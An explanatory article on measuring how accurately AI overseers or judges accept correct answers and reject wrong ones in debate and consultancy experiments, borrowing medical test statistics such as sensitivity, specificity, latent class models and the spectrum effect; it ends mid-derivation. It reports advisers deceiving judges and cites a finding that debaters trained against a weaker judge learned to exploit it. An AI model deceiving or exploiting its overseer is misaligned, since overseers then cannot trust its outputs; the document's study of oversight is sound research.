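# Scoring AI overseers when their accuracy depends on the question

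## How overseers are scored when the answer key is imperfect

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it or trains a model on it. The checker, called the overseer or judge, may be a person or another AI model. The overseer often knows less than the system under review, and researchers on "scalable oversight" look for ways to let such an overseer do the job anyway. Their experiments measure how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. These scores are hard to interpret because the experimenters' answer key contains mistakes, and because a judge who does well on easy questions may do badly on hard ones. Medical statisticians have worked on similar problems for decades, since doctors also have to rate tests without knowing for certain who is ill, and the methods below come largely from them.

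### One item, one verdict

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that used this arrangement with people. A judge saw a question about a science fiction story and two possible answers, but never saw the story. In one format, called consultancy, an adviser who had read the story argued for one of the answers, supported it with short verified quotations and took questions from the judge. The adviser had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. In the other format, called debate, two advisers who had both read the story argued for opposite answers.

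A consultancy session has one item, which consists of a question, a proposed answer and any arguments the overseer gets to read. The overseer gives one verdict, accept or reject. A lot of ordinary AI use is similar. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to a consultancy judge.

The judge can also be a model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model write a program for a competition problem or solve a visual logic puzzle, then asked a weaker model to label the result correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the weaker model read the stronger model's defence of its own answer. In debate, it also read comments from a critic, which was free to agree or disagree.

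Experimenters score verdicts against a reference standard, an expert label or answer key that they treat as the truth. Michael and colleagues took theirs from an existing reading-comprehension dataset and kept only questions on which every annotator with unlimited time had agreed. Even so, when asked afterwards, the debaters rated the marked answer as arguable in 10% of cases and as probably or definitely wrong in another 3%. Michael and colleagues concluded that the best score a judge could expect was about 92.5%. Programming tests can be faulty too. Elasky and colleagues found tests in one coding benchmark that did not match the written task, after debate transcripts exposed the mismatch.

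### Sensitivity, specificity and informativeness

An overseer's sensitivity is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and its specificity is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. In a study by Michael and colleagues, human judges advised by the language model GPT-4 reached the right verdict in 74% of the sessions where it defended the correct answer and 87% of those where it defended the wrong one, so their sensitivity was 0.74 and their specificity 0.87. Human advisers deceived the judges more often, in 40% of their dishonest sessions, which lowered specificity to 0.60. Overall accuracy with human advisers was 74%, so if honest and dishonest sessions were equally common, sensitivity must have been close to 0.88.

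The judge's informativeness, J, is the sum of the two rates minus 1, and is called Youden's J in medicine. It equals the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A perfect judge has a J of 1 and a guesser has a J of 0. The judges above had a J of 0.61 with GPT-4 as adviser and about 0.48 with human advisers.

Accuracy depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, but also on θ, the share of proposed answers that are correct, which has nothing to do with the judge. It equals θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × specificity. If 90% of the proposed answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 90% accurate and has a J of 0. Something close to this happens in "open" consultancy, where the adviser picks which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that the judge was equally convinced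 whether or not the adviser had picked the correct answer. That amounts to a J near zero, regardless of accuracy.

The two rates also show where an improvement comes from. On three of the five model pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, adding a critic cut the rate of accepting wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of rejecting correct ones roughly unchanged, so nearly all of the gain in J came from specificity. The critic did not help on the other two pairings.

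A debate between two answers has no single proposed answer to accept, so a coin toss decides which of the two counts as "the proposed answer", and the judge accepts it by choosing it. The toss doesn't depend on which answer is right or where it appears, so the judge is equally likely to be right whether the proposed answer is correct or wrong. Sensitivity and specificity therefore both equal accuracy A, θ is one half, and J is 2A − 1. Experimenters get the same result by randomising the order of the answers. A bias towards whoever speaks first raises sensitivity and lowers specificity when the proposed answer comes first, but these effects cancel over both orders.

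Michael and colleagues assigned the answers to debaters at random, so the 84% accuracy in their human debates means a J of 0.68. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, generated every debate in both orders. Their human judges were 41.3% correct before reading a debate and 57.6% correct after it, so J rose from a negative value, −0.17, to 0.15. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

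All these figures depend on the assumption that the answer key is correct. Suppose instead that half the proposed answers are correct, that the key mislabels 7.5% of the correct answers and 7.5% of the incorrect ones, and that its errors are independent of the judge's. The measured J is then the true J multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.075, or 0.85, so the debate judges' 0.68 would correspond to a true J of 0.80 and a true accuracy of 90%. That correction is probably too large here, because Michael and colleagues told their judges to look for the answer the question writer had marked, and people can sometimes guess a mistaken key. But the correction generally goes in this direction. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, warn that treating a fallible reference as error-free leads to overestimating the test's error rates.

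### The latent class model

The correction just given requires knowing how often the key is wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when the true response is not available. They studied patient records, where any observer who records a fact may get it wrong. An oversight experiment can apply their method by treating the expert key as one more judge and estimating everyone's error rates, including the experts', from the pattern of who agrees with whom.

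The model is a latent class model, "latent" because the truth is a variable that nobody observes. Each proposed answer is correct with probability θ. Judge k accepts a correct answer with probability Seₖ (sensitivity) and rejects a wrong one with probability Spₖ (specificity). Given the truth, the judges err independently. The probability that judges 1 and 2 accept an item while judge 3 rejects it is then

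θ · Se₁ · Se₂ · (1 − Se₃) + (1 − θ) · (1 − Sp₁) · (1 − Sp₂) · Sp₃

with one term for the case where the answer is correct and one for the case where it is wrong. Let yᵢₖ be 1 if judge k accepts item i and 0 otherwise. The likelihood of the whole data set is a product of such sums over the items:

L = ∏ᵢ [ θ ∏ₖ Seₖ^(yᵢₖ) (1 − Seₖ)^(1 − yᵢₖ) + (1 − θ) ∏ₖ (1 − Spₖ)^(yᵢₖ) Spₖ^(1 − yᵢₖ) ]

The analyst looks for the values of θ, Seₖ and Spₖ that maximize L. Dawid and Skene did this with the EM algorithm, which starts from a rough guess about each item, such as the majority verdict, and then alternates between two easy steps. The first step treats the guesses as probabilities that the answers are correct and computes each judge's error rates as shares weighted by those probabilities. The second uses those error rates to recompute the probability that each answer is correct. The steps repeat until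 the estimates stabilize.

In Walter and Irwig's medical example, three radiologists independently read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. None of the men had a definitive diagnosis. The model estimated that 5.4% of them had the condition, and that the radiologists had sensitivities of 0.77, 0.64 and 0.75 and specificities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.99. The standard errors on the sensitivities ranged from 0.11 to 0.17, which is large for a study of this size, because only about 90 of the men would have had the condition.

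Researchers now apply the same model to panels of language models. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), for example, fits it to accept-or-reject verdicts, using a separate table of error rates for each judge.

Hui and Walter published a variant in 1980 that needs only two tests. As Lewis and Torgerson (2012) explain in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, it applies both tests in two populations where the disease is not equally common. Each population supplies three free frequencies, which gives six frequencies to estimate six unknowns (two prevalences and four error rates). An oversight team could do the same with two judges and two batches of answers, one from a strong model and one from a weak model. The design works badly when the two prevalences are close. It also requires each judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both batches,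 which is hard to believe if the weak model's mistakes are easier to spot.

### Why three judges are enough

Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts on an item. The eight frequencies add up to 1, so seven are free to vary. The model has seven parameters: θ, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two judges would give only three free frequencies, too few to determine five parameters.

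The equations here have a usable solution, which a matching count alone does not guarantee, and it is simple enough to work out by hand. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived it for three medical tests. Computer scientists found the same structure in work on classifiers. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) used the covariances between classifiers to rank them, and Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, added the three-way term that yields the full set of error rates.

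Start with two judges, j and k, and ask why their verdicts should go together at all. Under the model there is only one reason, which is that both respond to the truth. When an item changes from wrong to correct, judge j's probability of accepting it rises by Jⱼ and judge k's by Jₖ. The truth is a yes-or-no variable with variance θ(1 − θ), so the covariance of the two verdicts is

cⱼₖ = θ(1 − θ) Jⱼ Jₖ

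The same argument covers all three judges at once. Take each judge's verdict minus that judge's average acceptance rate, multiply the three differences together, and average over items. This gives the third central moment

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) J₁ J₂ J₃

Now put numbers in. Let 60% of the answers be correct, and let the judges be as follows.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Share of items accepted |
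|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Here θ(1 − θ) is 0.24. The covariances are 0.24 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.1152 for judges 1 and 2, 0.096 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.072 for judges 2 and 3. The third moment T is 0.24 × (−0.2) × 0.24 = −0.01152.

An analyst who sees only the verdicts can compute the three covariances, T and the acceptance rates, and must work out θ and the J's from them. Dividing T by the square root of the product of the three covariances cancels the J's and leaves V = (1 − 2θ)/√(θ(1 − θ)), which here is −0.408. Then V² = 1/6, so θ(1 − θ) = 1/(4 + V²) = 0.24, and θ is either 0.4 or 0.6. Because T is negative, θ must be 0.6, provided that the judges are better than guessers. For judge 1, c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.1536, and dividing by 0.24 gives J² = 0.64, so J is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 and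 0.5 for the other two judges. Judge 1's sensitivity is the acceptance rate plus (1 − θ)J, or 0.63 + 0.32 = 0.95. Its rate of accepting wrong answers is 0.63 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.15, so its specificity is 0.85. The same steps recover every other entry in the table. Applied to the radiologists' raw counts, they give a prevalence of 5.4% and J's of 0.75, 0.61 and 0.74, in line with what Walter and Irwig got by numerical maximisation.

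Pepe and Janes remarked that they had no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence estimate should depend only on V. One short explanation is that V is the skewness of the hidden truth variable. A yes-or-no variable is skewed in one direction when it is mostly "yes" and in the other when it is mostly "no", and three judges who all track the truth pass that skew on to their joint verdicts.

The recovery has weak points even when the model is exactly right. If one judge is a pure guesser, two of the covariances are zero and the formulas fail. T is also small and hard to measure. With 100 items in the example above, its standard error would be about 0.012, as large as T, so the analyst could barely tell whether θ is above or below one half.

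The same verdicts fit both θ = 0.6 and θ = 0.4, because replacing θ with 1 − θ and reversing the sign of every J leaves the covariances and T unchanged. In the second case, 40% of the answers are correct and all three judges are systematically wrong. The analyst has to rule this case out by assumption. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, require J to be positive, while Jaffe and colleagues require only that more than half of the judges beat guessing. Such an assumption is usually harmless, but it can fail on questions where people hold false beliefs, as with the judges in Carro and colleagues' study, who scored 41.3% before reading a debate.

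### The two assumptions

Everything so far relies on two assumptions about how judges err. The first, conditional independence, is that the judges' errors are unrelated once the truth of the item is fixed. If an answer is wrong, for example, knowing that judge 1 accepted it doesn't help us predict whether judge 2 did. The second, the constant-error assumption, is that a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every item. This is why Seₖ and Spₖ in the likelihood above are indexed by judge but not by item.

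With three judges, nobody can test either assumption from the verdicts, because fitting seven parameters uses all seven free frequencies and leaves none to check the fit. A fourth judge makes a test possible by giving 15 free frequencies for nine parameters, but Walter and Irwig caution that the test may have little power.

Statisticians have worried more about the assumption of conditional independence. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that without it, the Dawid–Skene method cannot identify the error rates. The assumption plainly fails when an analyst asks the same model three times and treats the answers as verdicts from three judges. Zhang and Martinez collected ten verdicts per item from each of seven models, and on the evenly balanced part of their benchmark, the ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

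The constant-error assumption gets less attention, and for AI overseers it looks at least as doubtful. In one of the pairings of Elasky and colleagues, the judge could solve about 65% of the programming problems unaided. On those problems, it has a fair chance of working out whether a proposed program is correct. On the rest, it relies much more on the arguments in front of it. Wrong answers also vary, since one program may fail on an obvious input and another only on a rare case that the judge would have to think of. A single specificity probably doesn't describe both. Specificity also varies with the adviser. The judges of Michael and colleagues had a specificity of 0.87 against GPT-4 and 0.60 against skilled humans.

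Medicine has the same problem, called the spectrum effect, in which a test's error rates vary with the kind of patient. Lewis and Torgerson call accuracy "a population specific parameter". Walter and Irwig observed in 1988 that some patients are easy to diagnose while others have borderline disease, and they gave this as a reason to doubt conditional independence, since doctors with similar training tend to misdiagnose the same patients. Items that are hard for one overseer are likely to be hard for another, so when the constant-error assumption fails, conditional independence can easily fail too.

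## The spectrum effect in medical testing

The idea goes back to 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that a study can give a false picture of how a test will perform in practice if it covers too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. By range, or "spectrum", they meant such things as the disease's severity, location in the body and symptoms. Other researchers then began to use the term "spectrum bias", which Ransohoff and Feinstein had not used, according to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*.

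Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum Bias or Spectrum Effect?*, proposed replacing the term "spectrum bias" with "spectrum effect". A test that finds advanced cancers more reliably than early ones has two different sensitivities. This difference is real, and it causes errors when a researcher averages over both groups and a doctor applies the average to a different kind of patient.

Textbooks still tend to define sensitivity as a single number per test. Weisenthal and Chowdhry (2025), in *The information mismatch, and how to fix it*, argue that this definition hides the constant-error assumption, with patients in place of items. If x stands for everything else the doctor knows about the patient, the assumption is that

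p(positive | disease, x) = p(positive | disease)

and likewise for people without the disease. Their example is a patient with a swollen calf. The doctor uses a checklist called the Wells score to estimate the probability of a clot in a deep vein, orders an ultrasound, and updates the estimate using a published sensitivity and specificity. The Wells score takes account of how tender and swollen the leg is, but the published sensitivity is an average over all kinds of patients. Severe clots are often easier to detect, so the right sensitivity for a very swollen leg is probably higher than the published one.

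### Borderline cases and lookalikes

Doctors define many diseases by a cut-off on a continuous scale. A person has diabetes, for example, if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L. No laboratory measures glucose perfectly, so suppose the measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 mmol/L. Someone whose true value is 8.0 will almost never get a reading below 7.0, but this happens 5% of the time at a true value of 7.5 and 37% of the time at 7.1.

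The test's sensitivity therefore depends on where the diabetics fall on the scale. With the same laboratory and cut-off, the test detects 82% of them if half are at 7.1 and half at 8.0, and 96% if only a tenth are at 7.1 and the rest at 8.0.

Specificity works the same way from the other side. A healthy person at 6.9 has a 37% chance of a false alarm, and a healthy person at 6.0 has practically none. But false alarms also have a second source, which is that few markers belong to one disease only. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of B-type natriuretic peptide, a substance in the blood that helps doctors to diagnose heart failure. Its level can also rise in kidney failure and in high blood pressure in the lungs. A study that compares heart failure patients with healthy volunteers will produce few false alarms, while a hospital ward full of kidney patients will produce many. (The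 counterparts in AI oversight are correct answers that look doubtful and wrong answers that look right.)

A study can easily leave out the difficult cases. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine evaluating a pregnancy test at an antenatal clinic, where most of the women are clearly pregnant and the rest are friends or relatives who very probably aren't. The test would look more accurate there than in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

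### A model with a continuous trait

Brenner and Gefeller showed in 1997 how these errors add up over a population, and Usher-Smith and colleagues ran simulations with a similar approach. Each person has a true value X on some scale, and has the disease if X is at or above a threshold c. The test gives an estimate Z, equal to X plus some error, and is positive if Z is at or above c. Sensitivity is P(Z ≥ c | X ≥ c) and specificity is P(Z < c | X < c). Both depend on the distribution of X and the size of the error.

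In the first simulation, X follows a single bell curve, and prevalence changes because the whole curve shifts while the threshold stays fixed. When half the population has the disease, the threshold is at the mean. When only 2.3% have it, the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, and most people with the disease are only just above it. As prevalence falls from 50% to 2.3%, the share of ill people within 0.3 standard deviations of the threshold rises from 24% to 53%, while the share of healthy people that close to it falls from 24% to 2%. So lower prevalence means lower sensitivity and higher specificity. Each rate varied by about 30% over the range that Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated.

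In their second simulation, the distribution of X has two humps, one for mostly healthy people and one for mostly ill people, with few people in between. A population like this can arise when researchers recruit patients from a hospital and controls from the community. With 20% of people ill in both cases, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% for the single curve, compared with 98% and 99% for the two humps. A study can therefore match the prevalence of the target population and still get the error rates wrong.

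Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical family doctor considering whether to buy a test for bacterial infection. One study of the test compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. Another study tested the general population and reported a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. About 10% of the doctor's patients with a cold or sore throat have a bacterial infection. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 78% chance of infection based on the first study's figures, but only 50% based on the second's, which makes antibiotics a much less attractive option.

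Most of that drop comes from the fall in specificity. If only sensitivity fell, from 97% to 72%, the probability would be 73%, whereas the fall in specificity alone would lower it to 57%. The example also overstates the drop slightly. Specificity was 95% at a prevalence of 20% in the single-curve simulation and should be even higher at 10%, so 92% is too low for that model. With a specificity of 95%, the probability after a positive result would be 62%.

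Real studies that pick clear-cut patients do seem to overstate their tests' accuracy, though by an uncertain amount. The textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* attributes this to recruitment. Researchers who recruit ill and healthy people separately, rather than starting with people whose status is unknown, tend to end up with obvious cases of each. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, compared designs across 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in ill people divided by the odds in healthy people. Studies of severe cases and healthy controls had an odds ratio 4.9 times as high as other studies, the largest difference for any design flaw, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. Moving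 from 85% and 95% to 98% and 99%, as in the simulations, multiplies the diagnostic odds ratio by about 45. Because this is above the top of the interval, the simulated change is better read as an illustration of the mechanism than as a typical effect size.

### How much accuracy varies in practice

Direct evidence on real tests comes mostly from comparing many studies of the same test. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, each about a different test, with 416 studies in all. For 8 of the 23 tests, the reviewers found a statistically significant association between prevalence (the share of ill people in a study) and the test's sensitivity or specificity. Sensitivity and specificity differed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the studies with the lowest and highest prevalence. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence.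 Sensitivity showed no consistent trend.

Prevalence can't itself change a test's sensitivity, because sensitivity is calculated only from ill people, and adding more healthy people to a study leaves it unchanged. But prevalence is a rough marker for things that do affect sensitivity, such as how severe the cases are and how the patients got to the clinic.

A later, much larger analysis of 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses found both trends that the single-curve model predicts. In studies in the top quarter of prevalence within their meta-analysis, the odds that a test detected an ill person were 1.47 times those in the bottom quarter, and the odds that it cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times those in the bottom quarter. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the bottom quarter would therefore have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 81% in the top quarter.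 These changes are noticeable but much smaller than those in the most dramatic examples.

A letter in reply, *Why sensitivity and specificity were 'associated with' prevalence*, objects that the data points belong to different tests for different conditions, and that a study of blood clots in the lung has no logical link with a study of stomach bacteria. It adds that a low-prevalence setting requires very high specificity. If so, people will tend to use more specific tests in such settings, and a trend can appear even though no single test's accuracy changes. The objection is fair for a plain pooling of all 6,909 studies, but it is weaker against this analysis, which ranked each study's prevalence against others in the same meta-analysis and found trends in the same directions when it estimated them within each meta-analysis. Researchers in low-prevalence settings might still choose stricter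 cut-offs for the same test, which would produce the trend without any difference between patients.

Errors in the reference standard can also look like a spectrum effect. Suppose a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% for every kind of patient, and the reference mislabels 5% of the ill and 5% of the healthy, independently of the test. If half the patients are ill, a researcher who trusts the reference will measure 86% for both rates. If 10% are ill, the measured sensitivity will be 64% and the measured specificity just under 90%. Sensitivity drops this far because nearly a third of the patients labeled ill are actually healthy, and the test's correct negative results for them are counted as errors. Measured sensitivity therefore rises with prevalence while measured specificity falls, as in the 6,909 studies.

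In *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) compared the accuracy of 13 tests in patients who had just come to a doctor and in patients whom a doctor had already referred to a specialist. The data came from nine systematic reviews covering 156 studies. Before referral, seven tests had higher sensitivity and lower specificity, two were higher on both, and four were lower on both. Ultrasound for sinusitis, one of those four, had a sensitivity 22 points lower and a specificity 7 points lower before referral. None of the 13 tests had the pattern usually expected before referral, which is lower sensitivity and higher specificity, because the disease is less developed and fewer of the healthy patients resemble the ill ones.

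Many of these differences are uncertain, since the confidence intervals for the two settings overlapped for six of the seven tests based on signs and symptoms. Vijfschagt and colleagues also suggest why the expected pattern might fail. A family doctor who fears missing a melanoma may call a mole suspicious on weaker evidence than a specialist would, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Less practice with ultrasound could lower both. In these cases the person reading the test changes along with the patients, which the theory about borderline cases does not account for.

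The most detailed study here is Elie and Coste's *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (2008), which reanalysed data on 1,781 French women. Of these, 1,320 had come for routine screening and 461 to a referral clinic after an earlier abnormal smear. All had a cervical smear test and a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes cervical cancer. For the reference standard, all had a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal.

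| Group | Share with disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 5% | 70% | 94% |
| Referral clinic | 62% | 93% | 60% |
| HPV-negative | 6% | 64% | 93% |
| HPV-positive | 53% | 95% | 76% |

Averaged over all the women, sensitivity was about 89% and specificity about 90%. No group in the table comes near that pair of figures.

Pathologists who knew nothing of the woman's history also gave each smear a second reading. In that reading, specificity was 92% in the screening group and 77% in the referral group, a gap of 15 points instead of 34. Elie and Coste attribute the larger gap in the first reading to the context those readers had. A pathologist who knows that a woman has come from a referral clinic expects to see something wrong. Much of the apparent spectrum effect therefore came from the readers' expectations, and the 15-point gap is a better guide to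 how the cases themselves differed.

### When the effect changes a decision

Doctors mostly want to know what a test result means for a particular patient, and for that they need the likelihood ratios. The positive likelihood ratio, L₊, is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). The negative likelihood ratio, L₋, is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. The doctor multiplies the odds of disease before the test by L₊ after a positive result, or by L₋ after a negative one, to get the updated odds.

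Goehring, Perrier and Morabia (2003), in *Spectrum bias*, use likelihood ratios to distinguish spectrum bias from spectrum effects, which others had treated as the same thing. They use the term "spectrum bias" only for a spectrum effect that also distorts the probability of disease after the test. They measure the bias by dividing a subgroup's likelihood ratio by the ratio for all patients. A value of 1 means that a doctor who uses the overall ratio gets the right probability for the subgroup, whatever the prevalence. They argue that most spectrum effects don't harm decisions, because sensitivity and specificity usually move in opposite directions between subgroups, which leaves the likelihood ratios about the same.

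The argument can't hold for both ratios at once. Solving the two definitions for specificity gives

specificity = (L₊ − 1) / (L₊ − L₋)

and sensitivity is then L₊ × (1 − specificity). For any test that carries some information, the two likelihood ratios thus fix both error rates. If sensitivity or specificity differs between two groups, at least one likelihood ratio has to differ as well. What remains open is which one changes and by how much.

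A small made-up case shows the possibilities. In each group below, 20% of patients have the disease.

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | L₊ | L₋ | Probability of disease after a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patients | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.11 | 69% | 2.7% |
| Milder cases, slightly fewer lookalikes | 0.72 | 0.92 | 9.0 | 0.30 | 69% | 7.1% |
| Milder cases, more lookalikes | 0.72 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 0.35 | 47% | 8.0% |

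In the second group, sensitivity has dropped by 18 points, but a positive result means exactly what it did before. This is the situation Goehring and colleagues have in mind. A negative result, however, now leaves more than twice the risk of disease. That matters to a doctor who uses the test to send people home, but not to one who is choosing whom to treat after a positive result. The test's informativeness J has also fallen, from 0.80 to 0.64, which is still a problem for anyone who wants to rate the test itself. In the third group, both results mislead a doctor who relies on the typical figures.

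Both likelihood ratios can change even when sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions. In the single-curve simulation of Usher-Smith and colleagues, sensitivity and specificity did so throughout, and the likelihood ratios still changed tenfold. The same happened with the smear test. L₊ was 12.3 in screening and 2.3 in the referral clinic, against roughly 8.7 for all the women combined, so the bias on the scale of Goehring and colleagues was about 1.4 in screening and 0.27 in the clinic. After a positive smear, a woman in the referral clinic had a 79% probability of disease, but a doctor who used the screening group's ratio would have estimated 95%.

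Goehring and colleagues applied their measure to 15 examples from the literature and discussed three at length. They found spectrum bias in two of these, the electrocardiogram for diagnosing an enlarged heart chamber in people of different body mass and the dipstick test for urinary infection. In the third, exercise electrocardiography for coronary heart disease, they found no bias between subgroups by age, sex or other illnesses. Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues had studied the dipstick test in 366 consecutive adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992).

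That last result may depend on which subgroups one picks. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of an exercise test for coronary disease in which L₊ was 17.0 for patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 for those above 140. A finding of "no bias" can also result from too little data. Elie and Coste concluded that age affected the smear test's error rates in ordinary reading but not its likelihood ratios. By the algebra above, the ratios must have changed too, but by too little for them to detect. Before adjustment for other factors, L₊ was 11.7 in women under 35 and 6.8 in older women.

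Goehring and colleagues are right that a difference in sensitivity alone doesn't show that anyone will make a worse decision. But researchers need to check the likelihood ratios each time, and they often don't. In 8 of the 13 earlier subgroup studies that Elie and Coste list, nobody had checked them.

### Remedies

The first remedy is to choose the right patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing a test on one group of people and evaluating it on another. Both groups should include a wide range of disease states and ideally come from the population that will use the test. Enrolling every eligible patient in order of arrival helps keep difficult cases in the sample. In the comparison by Rutjes and colleagues, studies that did not enrol consecutive patients had diagnostic odds ratios 1.5 times as high as those that did. A representative sample gives the right average for one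 population, but a doctor elsewhere can't tell from it how far off that average will be for their own patients.

To reveal a spectrum effect, a study has to report its results by subgroup. Under the STARD reporting standards for diagnostic studies, researchers should describe how severe their patients' disease was and show how accuracy varied between subgroups, readers and centres. Mulherin and Miller recommend reporting separate sensitivities, specificities and likelihood ratios for each stratum, and note that sample size is the main limit. For example, the smear study included 1,781 women, but only 70 of those in the screening group had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval around the test's 70% sensitivity in that group extends about 11 points either way. Splitting those 70 women further by age or HPV status would leave very few in each subgroup.

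Compliance has been poor. Of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied the 6,909 studies, 14 discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy and 7 analysed subgroups by prevalence.

Elie and Coste prefer regression, which uses all the patients at once. Let D be 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 otherwise, and let x be a feature such as HPV status. The model for a positive result is

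log odds of a positive = a + bD + cx + dDx

This reduces to a + cx for healthy patients, which gives the false alarm rate and so the specificity, and to a + b + (c + d)x for ill patients, which gives the sensitivity. Here c measures how far the feature shifts everyone towards a positive result. If d is zero, the shift is the same for the ill and the healthy, and any feature that raises sensitivity must lower specificity. In the smear data, a positive HPV test multiplied the odds of a positive smear by about 4 in healthy women and by about 11 in women with the disease. So d was above zero, and the smear separated ill from healthy women better in the HPV-positive group.

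Regression can also handle several features together. Smoking, European origin and education each seemed to affect the smear test's accuracy when analysed separately, but all three dropped out of the model once Elie and Coste included HPV status, age and setting. However, regression requires assumptions about the form of the relationship, and interaction terms such as d are hard to estimate precisely.

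Weisenthal and Chowdhry discuss the more radical option of no longer using sensitivity and specificity at the bedside, and instead predicting the probability of disease directly from the patient's features and test result together. This avoids combining an estimate for the individual patient with an average over many patients. But it would require a great many new studies, and although it answers the doctor's question about a patient, it doesn't give a score for the test.

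Subgroup tables and regressions both require that someone recorded the relevant feature and established who was ill. Even the smear study only partly met the second condition, because women whose colposcopy looked normal never had a biopsy.

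## How overseer accuracy changes with question difficulty and argument quality

The medical cases apply to oversight if we treat correct answers as ill patients and acceptance as a positive test. A correct answer to a hard question is like a mild case, which a test can easily miss. A plausible wrong answer is like the patient with kidney failure whose blood test suggests heart failure. Hard questions should therefore lower a judge's sensitivity, and plausible mistakes should lower its specificity. Experiments with AI judges mostly support this.

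The comparison with medical tests is imperfect. Someone with a fasting glucose of 7.1 mmol/L is only just diabetic, but a correct answer to a hard question is as correct as any other. A question's difficulty also depends on the judge, so an answer that is hard for a small model to assess can be easy for a large one. A judge can do worse than guessing if it works out a wrong answer of its own and rejects any answer that disagrees with it. An AI system trained against a judge may also adapt to it, whereas diseases don't adapt to tests. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

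### Hard questions and strong answering models

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks and then judge one another's answers. The problems covered mathematics (2,347), college-level knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in ordinary language (901). The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty score, d, is the average share of right answers across all 15 models, so a high d means an easy problem. The researchers drew eight answers from each set of 64, four right and four wrong where possible, and every model judged them without seeing the answer key.

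Zhou and colleagues then sorted the problems into four equal groups by d. Sensitivity rose steadily from the hardest quarter to the easiest, in all three subject areas and across model families. Specificity showed no steady trend. They present the quartile results as curves, but give some balanced accuracy figures for narrower bands of difficulty in mathematics. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and equals (J + 1)/2. On problems with d between 0.1 and 0.3, it levelled off at around 0.65 (a J of 0.3) however good the judge was at solving problems. On problems with d between 0.4 and 0.5, the model Qwen3-32B reached about 0.75 (a J of 0.5).

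Difficulty can affect one error rate and not the other because judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question asks how likely the two bags are to match. Bob chooses from six balls, and the bags match if he returns either of the two that share a colour, so the answer is 1/3. A small model got this right, but GPT-4o, as judge, arrived at 1/5 and rejected the correct answer.

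A judge who did nothing except solve and compare would show the asymmetry clearly. Suppose a question has m options, and the judge finds the right one with probability p and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. It accepts the proposed answer only if it matches its own. Then

sensitivity = p

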